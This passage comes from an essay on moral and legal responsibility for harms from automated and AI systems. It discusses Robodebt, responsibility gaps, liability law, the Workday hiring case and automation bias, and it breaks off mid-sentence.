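Even when nobody hides, the person responsible can be hard to find. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. Suppose the developer knows its scores are unreliable for people who have recently changed jobs, the lender knows where it has set the threshold, and the loan officer knows Ruth has changed jobs twice. Together they know enough to see that her refusal may be a mistake, but none of them knows enough alone. Each could have asked the others, so part of the problem is ordinary culpable ignorance shared among several people. Thompson didn't think officials should escape individual responsibility merely because there were many of them.

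In *Responsibility for Justice*, Iris Marion Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because the landlord is selling the building. Sandy finds somewhere else she can barely afford, but she can't pay the deposit of three months' rent and faces homelessness. The people she deals with treat her decently and follow accepted rules. Young calls the result structural injustice, meaning that the combined effect of many people's acceptable actions leaves some people open to deprivation or domination.

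Automated decisions can easily produce this effect. Suppose ten lenders each refuse 20% of applicants. If they judged independently, the chance that all ten would refuse a given applicant would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all bought the same score and used the same threshold, it would be 20%. Real lenders fall between these extremes, since even human clerks read the same credit files. But with a shared score, each lender could defend its own rule and still help shut a fifth of applicants out of borrowing altogether.

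Young held that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to change it, but is not to blame for what it has already done. Martha Nussbaum objected that people who have this duty and do nothing become blameworthy over time. Nussbaum seems right about the lenders. Their conduct looks acceptable at first, but it becomes harder to defend once somebody has counted the people they all refuse.

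### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme billed people for welfare payments they had supposedly received in error. It used no machine learning, and the step that caused most of the harm was a division that a clerk could have done on paper.

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces an overview of the scheme by the Royal Commission that investigated it. Entitlement to benefits depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight. But employers reported a total to the tax office, and could give the whole financial year as the period in which the person had earned it. The scheme compared this total with what the person had declared and asked her to explain any difference online. If she didn't reply, or agreed with the total, the software spread it evenly across the period. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the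 benefit she had received.

Suppose a student, Dan, receives A$500 a fortnight from July to December, while he earns nothing. He graduates, and from January to June he earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefits. His employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, which in Australia starts in July. Spread over 26 fortnights, this comes to A$1,000 each. To simplify the real rules, let the benefit fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The software then finds that Dan was overpaid in all 13 fortnights on benefits:

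13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850.

The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring Dan's bill to A$6,435. Dan owes nothing, but if he logs on and correctly confirms that he earned A$26,000, he triggers the debt himself. An expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission notes in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

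Before Robodebt, officials manually reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year, choosing the most suspicious and contacting employers where necessary. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to use averaging on most of the rest. According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. Canberra Daily reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

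Some officials knew about the legal problem from the beginning. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law, and policy staff warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which was to run the scheme, told ministers that the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes. By 3 March a draft for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

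By the end of 2016 the public was complaining about inaccurate debts, and some people suggested that averaging was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, looked into the scheme and decided in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that averaging continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the scheme did not comply with the law.

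The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its judgement that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, partly because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial.

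### Where the people behind Robodebt stand

The department pursued recipients for debts to save money. Genuine debts would have served that aim just as well, so billing people who owed nothing was probably a side effect, which puts it below purpose on the ladder from intention to accident. The department was more deliberate in making the debts hard to challenge. It left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. This fits agency laundering fairly well, since it made it harder for people to demand an account from anyone.

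If the officials who designed the scheme knew of the legal advice, they were reckless in 2015, because they had a specific warning that debts might be wrong and went ahead. Those who kept it running after the complaints of 2016 came closer to acting knowingly, because they could no longer treat false debts as a mere risk, though they may not have known how many there were. The Royal Commission suspected something similar. The Conversation quotes its view that elements of misfeasance in public office "appear to exist", and that wrong requires an official to be at least recklessly indifferent to whether he is acting lawfully.

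Withnell and Wilson misled others on purpose, but that doesn't mean they wanted anybody to receive a false debt. Withnell seems to have been reckless about the false debts rather than intending them, if the Royal Commission was right that he knew about both the averaging and the advice against it. The same is true of Wilson if, as the Commission found, she knew that the explanation given to the Ombudsman was false.

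Morrison's responsibility is disputed. The Royal Commission found that he understood the proposal to involve averaging and had been warned that this was unlawful. It also rejected his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says that the later investigation cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence. If he is right, he can still be criticised as negligent for not asking why a legal obstacle had disappeared within weeks, but if the Royal Commission was right, he was reckless. The finding that he wasn't corrupt doesn't settle this, because a minister can be negligent or reckless without being corrupt.

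The harm done by the other ministers on the committee was closer to accidental, since the proposal they read concealed the averaging, although they could have asked how such large savings were possible. The Ombudsman's office at least requested the legal advice, and received it with a misleading explanation. The Royal Commission still criticised the office as an ineffective check, so it may also have been negligent. Some frontline staff, by contrast, probably knew that particular debts were wrong but had little power over the scheme.

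Many people contributed to Robodebt, and not all of them acted acceptably. Some stopped a legal warning from reaching those who needed it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any proposal sent to other agencies or to Cabinet ministers include any legal advice about the need for new legislation. There was also plenty of thoughtlessness. Nobody consulted outside welfare groups about how the scheme would affect people, or tested the online screens on users before the launch.

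### Luck and regret

Another agency could average incomes just as carelessly but send out almost no false debts, because its clients all happen to earn the same salary every fortnight. No commission would ever investigate it. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams used the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where we judge people partly by results they didn't control. The two agencies seem equally to blame for their carelessness, since they took the same risk with the same information, but only one has hundreds of thousands of people to repay. Software makes such differences larger because one careless choice can affect everyone on the system.

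Luck also affects people who did nothing wrong. Williams describes a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Any bystander will be sorry it happened, but the driver will feel something different because he did it, and he may want to make amends. Williams calls this agent-regret. We would try to comfort the driver by telling him he wasn't to blame, but we would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on.

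People feel agent-regret only when they see the harm as something they did. A clerk who had wrongly billed Dan by hand could remember the case and write to him. Robodebt's designers wanted to remove staff from most cases, so an official who approved the scheme might never learn Dan's name. The compliance officers who dealt with upset recipients were probably more likely to feel this regret, even though they had not chosen to use averaging.

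## Who is responsible when nobody intended the harm?

Robodebt's victims could blame officials who had ignored a legal warning. In other cases, the people who build and use a system take reasonable care and it still does harm, or nobody can say what reasonable care would have been. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether anyone is responsible for such harm. Although they haven't settled the question, courts and legislatures can often make somebody pay without proof that anybody meant to do wrong.

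### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts with ordinary machines. If you use a candle in the normal way and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The difference is how much control you have. You know what the thing will do from an instruction manual, or from common knowledge in the case of a candle, so you can decide how to use it. You have much less control over a candle that explodes.

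Matthias thinks machines that learn are an exception to this pattern. Some tall buildings have lifts that adapt to the flow of passengers by trial and error. Suppose one leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the wait, because the lift had been adjusting its own settings since it went into service. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the wait doesn't show that anybody built the lift badly.

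Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Blaming the programmers may be unfair, because they may have warned the army that this could happen, and they can't predict everything a system will do once it learns from experience. The commanding officer is more natural to blame, since an officer who orders artillery fire is held responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But Sparrow thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair if the weapon really chooses its own targets. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but can't fully answer for what they do.

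The argument that Matthias and Sparrow share has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Nobody can predict and control some of the harmful things that learning machines do.
3. The machines themselves can't be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

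Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use fully autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

The first premise is ambiguous. The lift's manufacturer, like the developer whose agent occasionally deletes a file, can predict that somebody will suffer but not who. It could program the lift to collect anybody who has waited five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. Similarly, a commander who sends armed children into a village may not control whom they shoot, but he is to blame for sending them. Sparrow worries that we would be punishing the commander for choices he didn't make, but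 we blame a drunk driver for the death he causes as well as for the drinking, even though he doesn't choose whom he hits.

If people only need to foresee the kind of harm to be responsible for it, the gap becomes much smaller. It still includes harm of a kind nobody could have foreseen and, if blame still seems called for, harm that people foresaw and took every reasonable precaution against.

### Four kinds of gap

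*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps because AI can weaken different kinds of responsibility in different ways.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient why the software produced its diagnosis |
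| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain and justify their decisions to the public | A government buys decision software from a company that won't disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that limiting her product's harmful effects isn't her job |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about the culpability gap. The other gaps don't depend on a machine that learns, and even a culpability gap can arise in an ordinary bureaucracy. Robodebt's software did simple division, but a recipient who couldn't find out why she owed money still faced a gap in public accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how such gaps develop. Caseworkers who met the public used to have considerable discretion. Much of it has passed to the programmers who translate legislation into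 software and the analysts who manage the data, and outsiders rarely scrutinise their work. When several agencies exchange data, a citizen may not know which one made a mistake.

Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know they must obey international law, but lack the technical training to use the weapon lawfully or the confidence to resist a superior who wants quick results. This gap in active responsibility exists before anything goes wrong, and nobody will notice it if the first deployment happens to go well.

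The four gaps need different remedies. Software that explains its diagnoses would help the doctor talk to her patient, but would do nothing about the manager who thinks that harm is someone else's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise "solutionism", the belief that a new technical tool or liability rule will be enough. They propose designing for "meaningful human control", which means arranging people and machines so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons and abilities. This is still mainly an aim, and they leave the details to later work.

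### Is the gap real, and does it matter?

Some philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. This is plausible for much of what people do after something goes wrong. The tenants of the office tower can demand an explanation from the lift company, insist on repairs and refuse to renew its contract, even if nobody could have predicted the delay. But this does not show that anybody deserves blame for the executive's wait. Flexible practices can deal with most of the gaps in accountability and active responsibility, though a gap in culpability might remain.

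Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply to Sparrow that responsibility isn't the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain their view, we accept that nobody is to blame when a bridge collapses even though its engineers took all reasonable precautions. We can accept the same of AI if it reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person involved, and if failures are as rare as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we know what reasonable precautions are. Engineers have long experience with bridges, but people still disagree about the standard of care for AI. Their objection seems stronger for an AI agent released last month than for a credit score, which lenders have been testing for decades.

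Peter Königs grants that responsibility gaps may exist but thinks they needn't worry us much. He rejects the concern that companies will take fewer precautions if nobody can blame them, because a manufacturer or operator who was careless, reckless or malicious is still blameworthy, however autonomous the machine. A gap can arise only where nobody was at fault, so there was no bad conduct to deter.

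Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Yet even if every gap is by definition a problem, it may not be a serious one. His more substantial argument is that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous robot does, so its makers could always excuse themselves. But he means autonomy in a strict sense that resembles free will, and he says that nobody has yet built robots capable of making their own decisions. On that definition, today's software leaves no gap of this kind, and its makers can't use autonomy as an excuse. Königs therefore has the stronger argument about current systems, though in practice a victim may find it very hard to prove that the makers of an unpredictable system were careless.

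John Danaher goes further and welcomes some of these gaps. He starts from tragic choices, in which important moral considerations conflict and every option involves a serious loss. Suppose two patients have equally strong claims to the last bed in intensive care. A hospital could pretend that one answer is clearly right, or it could make a doctor choose and live with the guilt. Danaher thinks delegating the choice to a machine can spare people some of this psychological and moral burden. To get that benefit, we have to accept that nobody will be responsible for the choice.

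This works best when the choice really is tragic and unavoidable. If one patient had a much better chance of recovery, the software might have made a mistake, and treating its choice as nobody's fault would conceal the mistake. Someone also decided how many beds to buy. If an administrator had cut the budget, describing the deaths as the result of the software's tragic choice would shift responsibility away from the administrator, which would be a clear case of agency laundering.

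### Blaming the nearest person

When no one is obviously to blame, people may blame someone who was merely nearby. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for something she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

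One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to fly it themselves. They made mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them when flying by hand was hardest.

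In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

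Vasquez is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because she deserved some of the blame, though not necessarily all of it. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and she could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But Uber had reduced the number of people in its test cars from two to one, and did little to check that the remaining driver was paying attention, even though people predictably get bored when they watch a machine do a job well almost all the time.

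Whether an operator is a crumple zone depends partly on whether she had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm. Suppose Ruth's loan officer may overrule the score but has to process 40 applications an hour. That leaves her 90 seconds for each, and the screen doesn't show why a score is high. If she refuses a loan by mistake, her signature makes her easy to blame, even though she had no realistic chance of spotting the error. Sparrow describes a similar problem with fighter pilots, who make the final decision to fire but may rely on software to label other aircraft as friends or enemies.

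Requiring human approval is therefore not enough to close a responsibility gap. It can provide someone to punish while the people who designed that person's job escape scrutiny.

### Ignoring the machine's state of mind

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that a company could escape these rules by replacing an employee with a program that has no intentions. They hold that this substitution should not lower anyone's duty of care.

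They recommend two techniques that lawyers already use. Courts can ascribe an intention to a program, for example by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or they can apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. Either way, the obligation falls on the people and companies that design the program, use it or host it for others, not on the program itself.

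In United States defamation law, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to list a senator's crimes and it invents five. If the chatbot has no states of mind, the senator cannot prove that it acted with malice. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a product that may have a defective design, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, filtering harmful output, testing the system and keeping it up to date. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would have duties suited to its role. A user who published the list without checking it could also be liable.

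Ayres and Balkin defend the lower standard of proof by arguing that the law protects people who make honest mistakes because fear of a lawsuit may keep them quiet about things that are true and important, and a chatbot has no such fear. But the company that runs the chatbot does, and it might block every question about politicians' misconduct, including those the chatbot would have answered accurately. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't excuse malicious defamation merely because listeners would like to hear it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which concerns the true statements that a cautious company would suppress. Much depends on whether courts would count reasonable efforts at accuracy as sufficient care.

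Gervais and Nay rely more on attribution, which means treating what an agent does as the act of the person or company it works for, as the law often does with employees. American electronic commerce statutes also allow software to make a contract that no human has reviewed. Gervais and Nay explain that the decision to deploy the software for this purpose counts as the necessary intention.

Suppose a café's purchasing agent orders 500 chairs when the owner needed 50. If the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake, the café may have to pay, however carefully the owner chose and tested the software. In negligence, that care might have been a complete defence. Attribution therefore gives more protection to people who rely on an AI agent's actions, but it is harder on owners who did nothing wrong. It also requires a court to decide whose agent the software was. That is easy in the café's case,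 but the software behind Ruth's refusal could have been acting for the lender, the developer or both.

### What counts as carelessness

Negligence is the most common objective standard. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if she omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

Suppose an insurer uses software to decide claims. The software makes an error in 2% of cases, and each error costs the customer $3,000, so the expected harm per case is 0.02 × $3,000 = $60. The insurer could pay somebody $20 to review each case, which would catch half the errors and so prevent $30 of that harm. An insurer that skips the review is careless, because over 10,000 claims it saves $200,000 while its customers lose $300,000 that the review would have prevented.

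The result depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. If they usually trust the software and catch only a quarter of the errors, the review prevents $15 of harm at a cost of $20, and the insurer isn't careless to omit it. A review has to catch at least a third of the errors to be worth $20. But an insurer shouldn't be able to excuse itself by giving its reviewers too little time to read the files, so the comparison should include other precautions it could have taken.

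One such precaution is to review only the riskiest claims. Suppose the software can flag a fifth of the claims that contain four-fifths of the errors. Errors occur in 8% of flagged claims, so reviewing one prevents 0.5 × 0.08 × $3,000 = $120 of expected harm. The error rate in the other claims is 0.5%, so reviewing one prevents only $7.50. A reasonable insurer would review only the flagged claims.

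Even when an insurer has clearly been careless, its victims may struggle to win in court. A claimant must normally prove that the carelessness more likely than not caused her loss. In the original example there are 200 errors in 10,000 claims, and reviews would have caught about 100 of them. But if nobody can tell which 100, each victim can show only a 50% chance that a review would have helped her, which falls just short of that standard. All 200 could lose, although the insurer's carelessness harmed about half of them. Some courts compensate people for a lost chance, mainly in medical cases, and this seems fairer when software makes thousands of similar decisions.

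### Paying without fault

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies this approach to software, including AI, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985. Each member state must write the directive into national law by the same date, so some details will differ between countries.

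The victim must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. These rules fit an example from Matthias, in which a robot dog learns that it can save its battery by galloping and runs into a small child. He asks whether anybody is responsible, given that the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop. Under the directive, the child's parents wouldn't have to show that the manufacturer was negligent. A court deciding whether the robot was defective would consider its ability to keep learning after its sale, and the manufacturer couldn't escape liability simply because the robot had learned to gallop at home.

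The directive also helps victims who can't examine how a product works. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product is defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Two limits leave some harm uncompensated. A manufacturer isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Where the defence applies, victims can still bear the least foreseeable harm themselves, which worried Matthias most. The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Ruth's lost wages come from a refused loan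 rather than from an injury or damaged property, so the directive wouldn't help her.

### Discrimination without a motive

Under American employment law, an employer can be liable for a practice that treats everybody alike on paper but excludes a much larger share of one group, even if nobody intended that result. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and it often can't be traced to a particular person.

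A common first check is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 0.8 times the rate of the group selected most often. If screening software passes 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the threshold, so the employer would need to explain the gap.

The ratio alone proves little. With 50 applicants in each group, the software would have passed 30 men and 21 women, and a gap of that size would occur by chance roughly one time in ten even if it treated both groups identically. With 500 in each group, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. Courts therefore look at statistical significance too. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains that the applicant must first identify a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a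 protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs without the same effect.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading attempt to apply these rules to AI hiring software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through systems run by Workday, a human resources software company, and every application failed, according to CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026). He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it wasn't his employer. The court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*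 (2026). But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

On 16 May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen. The court did so even though the applicants had sought different jobs at different companies, which may have used Workday's features differently (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Collective action matters here because one rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software treats older people worse, while a large group can compare results.

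The latest ruling came on 22 June 2026. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the judge allowed claims under California's employment law to continue, including those of people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. The judge also rejected the argument that Workday can't be liable unless the employer is. A disability claim survived, based on the theory that software can infer illness from clues such as gaps in employment. The judge dismissed a late claim about Asian American applicants and struck out allegations about Workday's own hiring.

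None of this establishes that the software discriminates. Workday also disputes the legal basis of the age claim, arguing that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that two federal appeals courts have taken this view, but that the California district court hearing the case rejected it in 2017.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, citing guidance on AI hiring that it has since deleted. Private plaintiffs can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination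 law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, expected fewer federal cases and more private and state ones, and the progress of Mobley's California claims fits that prediction.

### Does paying for a harm answer the demand for blame?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that blame expresses victims' moral feelings, reinforces shared norms, discourages people from doing the same thing again and can lead to compensation. A payment compensates the victim, and it discourages carelessness if it is large and likely enough. The insurer that skips reviews saves $20 per case and causes $30 of avoidable harm. If only one victim in ten claims, it should expect to pay about $3 per case, so it saves money by staying careless.

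Even full compensation may leave people dissatisfied. Sparrow argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and the reasons for it. A company that settles a claim usually admits nothing and explains very little. Robodebt's victims settled in 2020, but Australia still set up the Royal Commission in 2022 to find out who was responsible. For similar reasons, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", which treats a change in liability rules as a substitute for changes in how people behave and explain themselves.

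Compensating the victims doesn't remove the reason to blame someone who was careless, but if nobody was at fault, it would be unfair to blame anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a worry that this leaves "no appropriate subject of punishment", but punishing an operator who could not have prevented the harm would add a second injustice.

Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have argued that a person can volunteer in advance to take the blame for what a robot will do, and Champagne cites Maximilian Kiener for the view that a person can also accept it afterwards. Suppose a hospital director signs a promise to answer for a diagnostic system. If the system makes an error that nobody could have foreseen, her signature doesn't make her careless, so it is hard to see how she could deserve blame. But she would owe the patient an explanation and an apology, and she would have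 to find out whether the same error could happen again.

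## How do individuals come to let AI decide for them?

Most people who hand decisions to AI never sign anything, unlike a hospital director who knowingly signs a promise to answer for a diagnostic system. They begin by asking the AI questions, and some months later they follow its recommendations without having decided to.

People can consult AI without delegating a decision to it. *The social consequences of AI delegation*, a preprint, notes that growing numbers of people consult AI before, alongside or instead of human experts on health, law and money, but that the evidence of delegation is uneven. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and then sees a doctor has only consulted it, but if she stays at home because the chatbot called the rash harmless, she has largely let it decide.

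### From second opinion to default

Lena teaches history and marks 120 essays a term. In the autumn she marks them all herself and pastes a few into a grading tool to compare its marks with hers. They usually match, so she starts looking at the tool's mark before she reads an essay, and later reads only the essays whose marks surprise her. By spring the school's software enters the tool's marks automatically, and Lena types a mark only if she wants to change one.

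Each of these steps is reasonable. Suppose the teacher needs ten minutes to read an essay and would change one mark in 50. If she read every essay, she would spend 500 minutes, over eight hours, for each mark she corrected. Her pupils might gain more if she spent that time preparing lessons.

But the estimate of one in 50 dates from the autumn, when she still read every essay. If the company updates the tool in March and it starts getting one mark in ten wrong, she probably won't notice. Even when she does check an essay, her agreement with the tool is now weaker evidence that it is right, because seeing its mark first influences her own.

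In the autumn, Lena used the tool's mark only when she had a reason to, but by spring she uses it by default and needs a reason to give a different one. She chose each step that led to this, but she never decided to let software grade her pupils.

### Trusting machines too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants who had no aid and had to watch the instruments. Participants also followed wrong instructions from the aid when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

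Psychologists call these errors of omission and commission. Lena makes an error of omission if she overlooks a plagiarised paragraph because the tool didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if she reads an essay and thinks it is good, but lets the tool's failing mark stand. If she never opens the essay, she may be careless, but she isn't ignoring evidence in front of her.

People also reject software that would serve them better than their own judgement. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, participants could tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite, algorithm appreciation.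 When their participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, they relied more on the same advice if they believed it came from an algorithm.

The two results are compatible, because most of Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Other experiments have found that people trust algorithms less with tasks they consider subjective, such as recommending a date. Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Lena's right to change marks may therefore make her comfortable with the tool even if she hardly ever changes one.

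If people lose trust in AI because they see it make mistakes, they should lose trust most slowly where mistakes are hard to see. A driver sent on a bad route notices the traffic jam, but someone given bad advice about a marriage may never realize it was bad, especially if it matched what they already believed. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which 1,502 American adults read fictional conversations where somebody asked for health advice. They trusted human nurses more than AI, but their trust depended most on whether the advice seemed intuitive. A chatbot that tells people what they expect to hear could therefore overcome much of their aversion to AI.

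That experiment recorded opinions about imaginary patients, and surveys of general attitudes are even less direct evidence of how people behave. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) uses the word "algority" for a person's tendency to treat algorithms as authorities where they might otherwise defer to human experts. In its survey, 610 people answered questions such as whether they would rather be judged by an AI or a human in a criminal case, and whether they would follow a navigation system or a friend's directions.

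People who trusted automation more were only slightly more willing to defer to AI. The largest correlation with trust was 0.26, for the view that AI could replace experts, so trust accounted for about 7% of the variation in (ranked) answers. The correlations for criminal judgement (0.18) and the navigation system (0.16) hardly differed, despite the abstract's claim that the link was particularly strong in high-stakes cases such as criminal justice. The researchers started with computer science students in Milan and asked them to pass the questionnaire on, so the sample doesn't represent Italians or people in general. They finished collecting answers in January 2024, when many respondents had little experience of chatbots.

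### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, observed what people do when a chatbot can think for them. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI system. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or deliberation. This differs from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator to help with her own reasoning (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*).

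They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants. The participants solved problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

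Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with having no chatbot, accuracy in the first experiment was about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. The pattern held under time pressure in the second experiment and when participants were paid for correct answers in the third.

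The 15-point fall in accuracy is the best evidence of surrender. Copying a wrong answer doesn't lower the score of someone who would have got the problem wrong anyway, so the fall must come from people who would have been right on their own.

It doesn't follow that they were foolish to ask. If the chatbot is right with probability p, access to it changes expected accuracy by roughly

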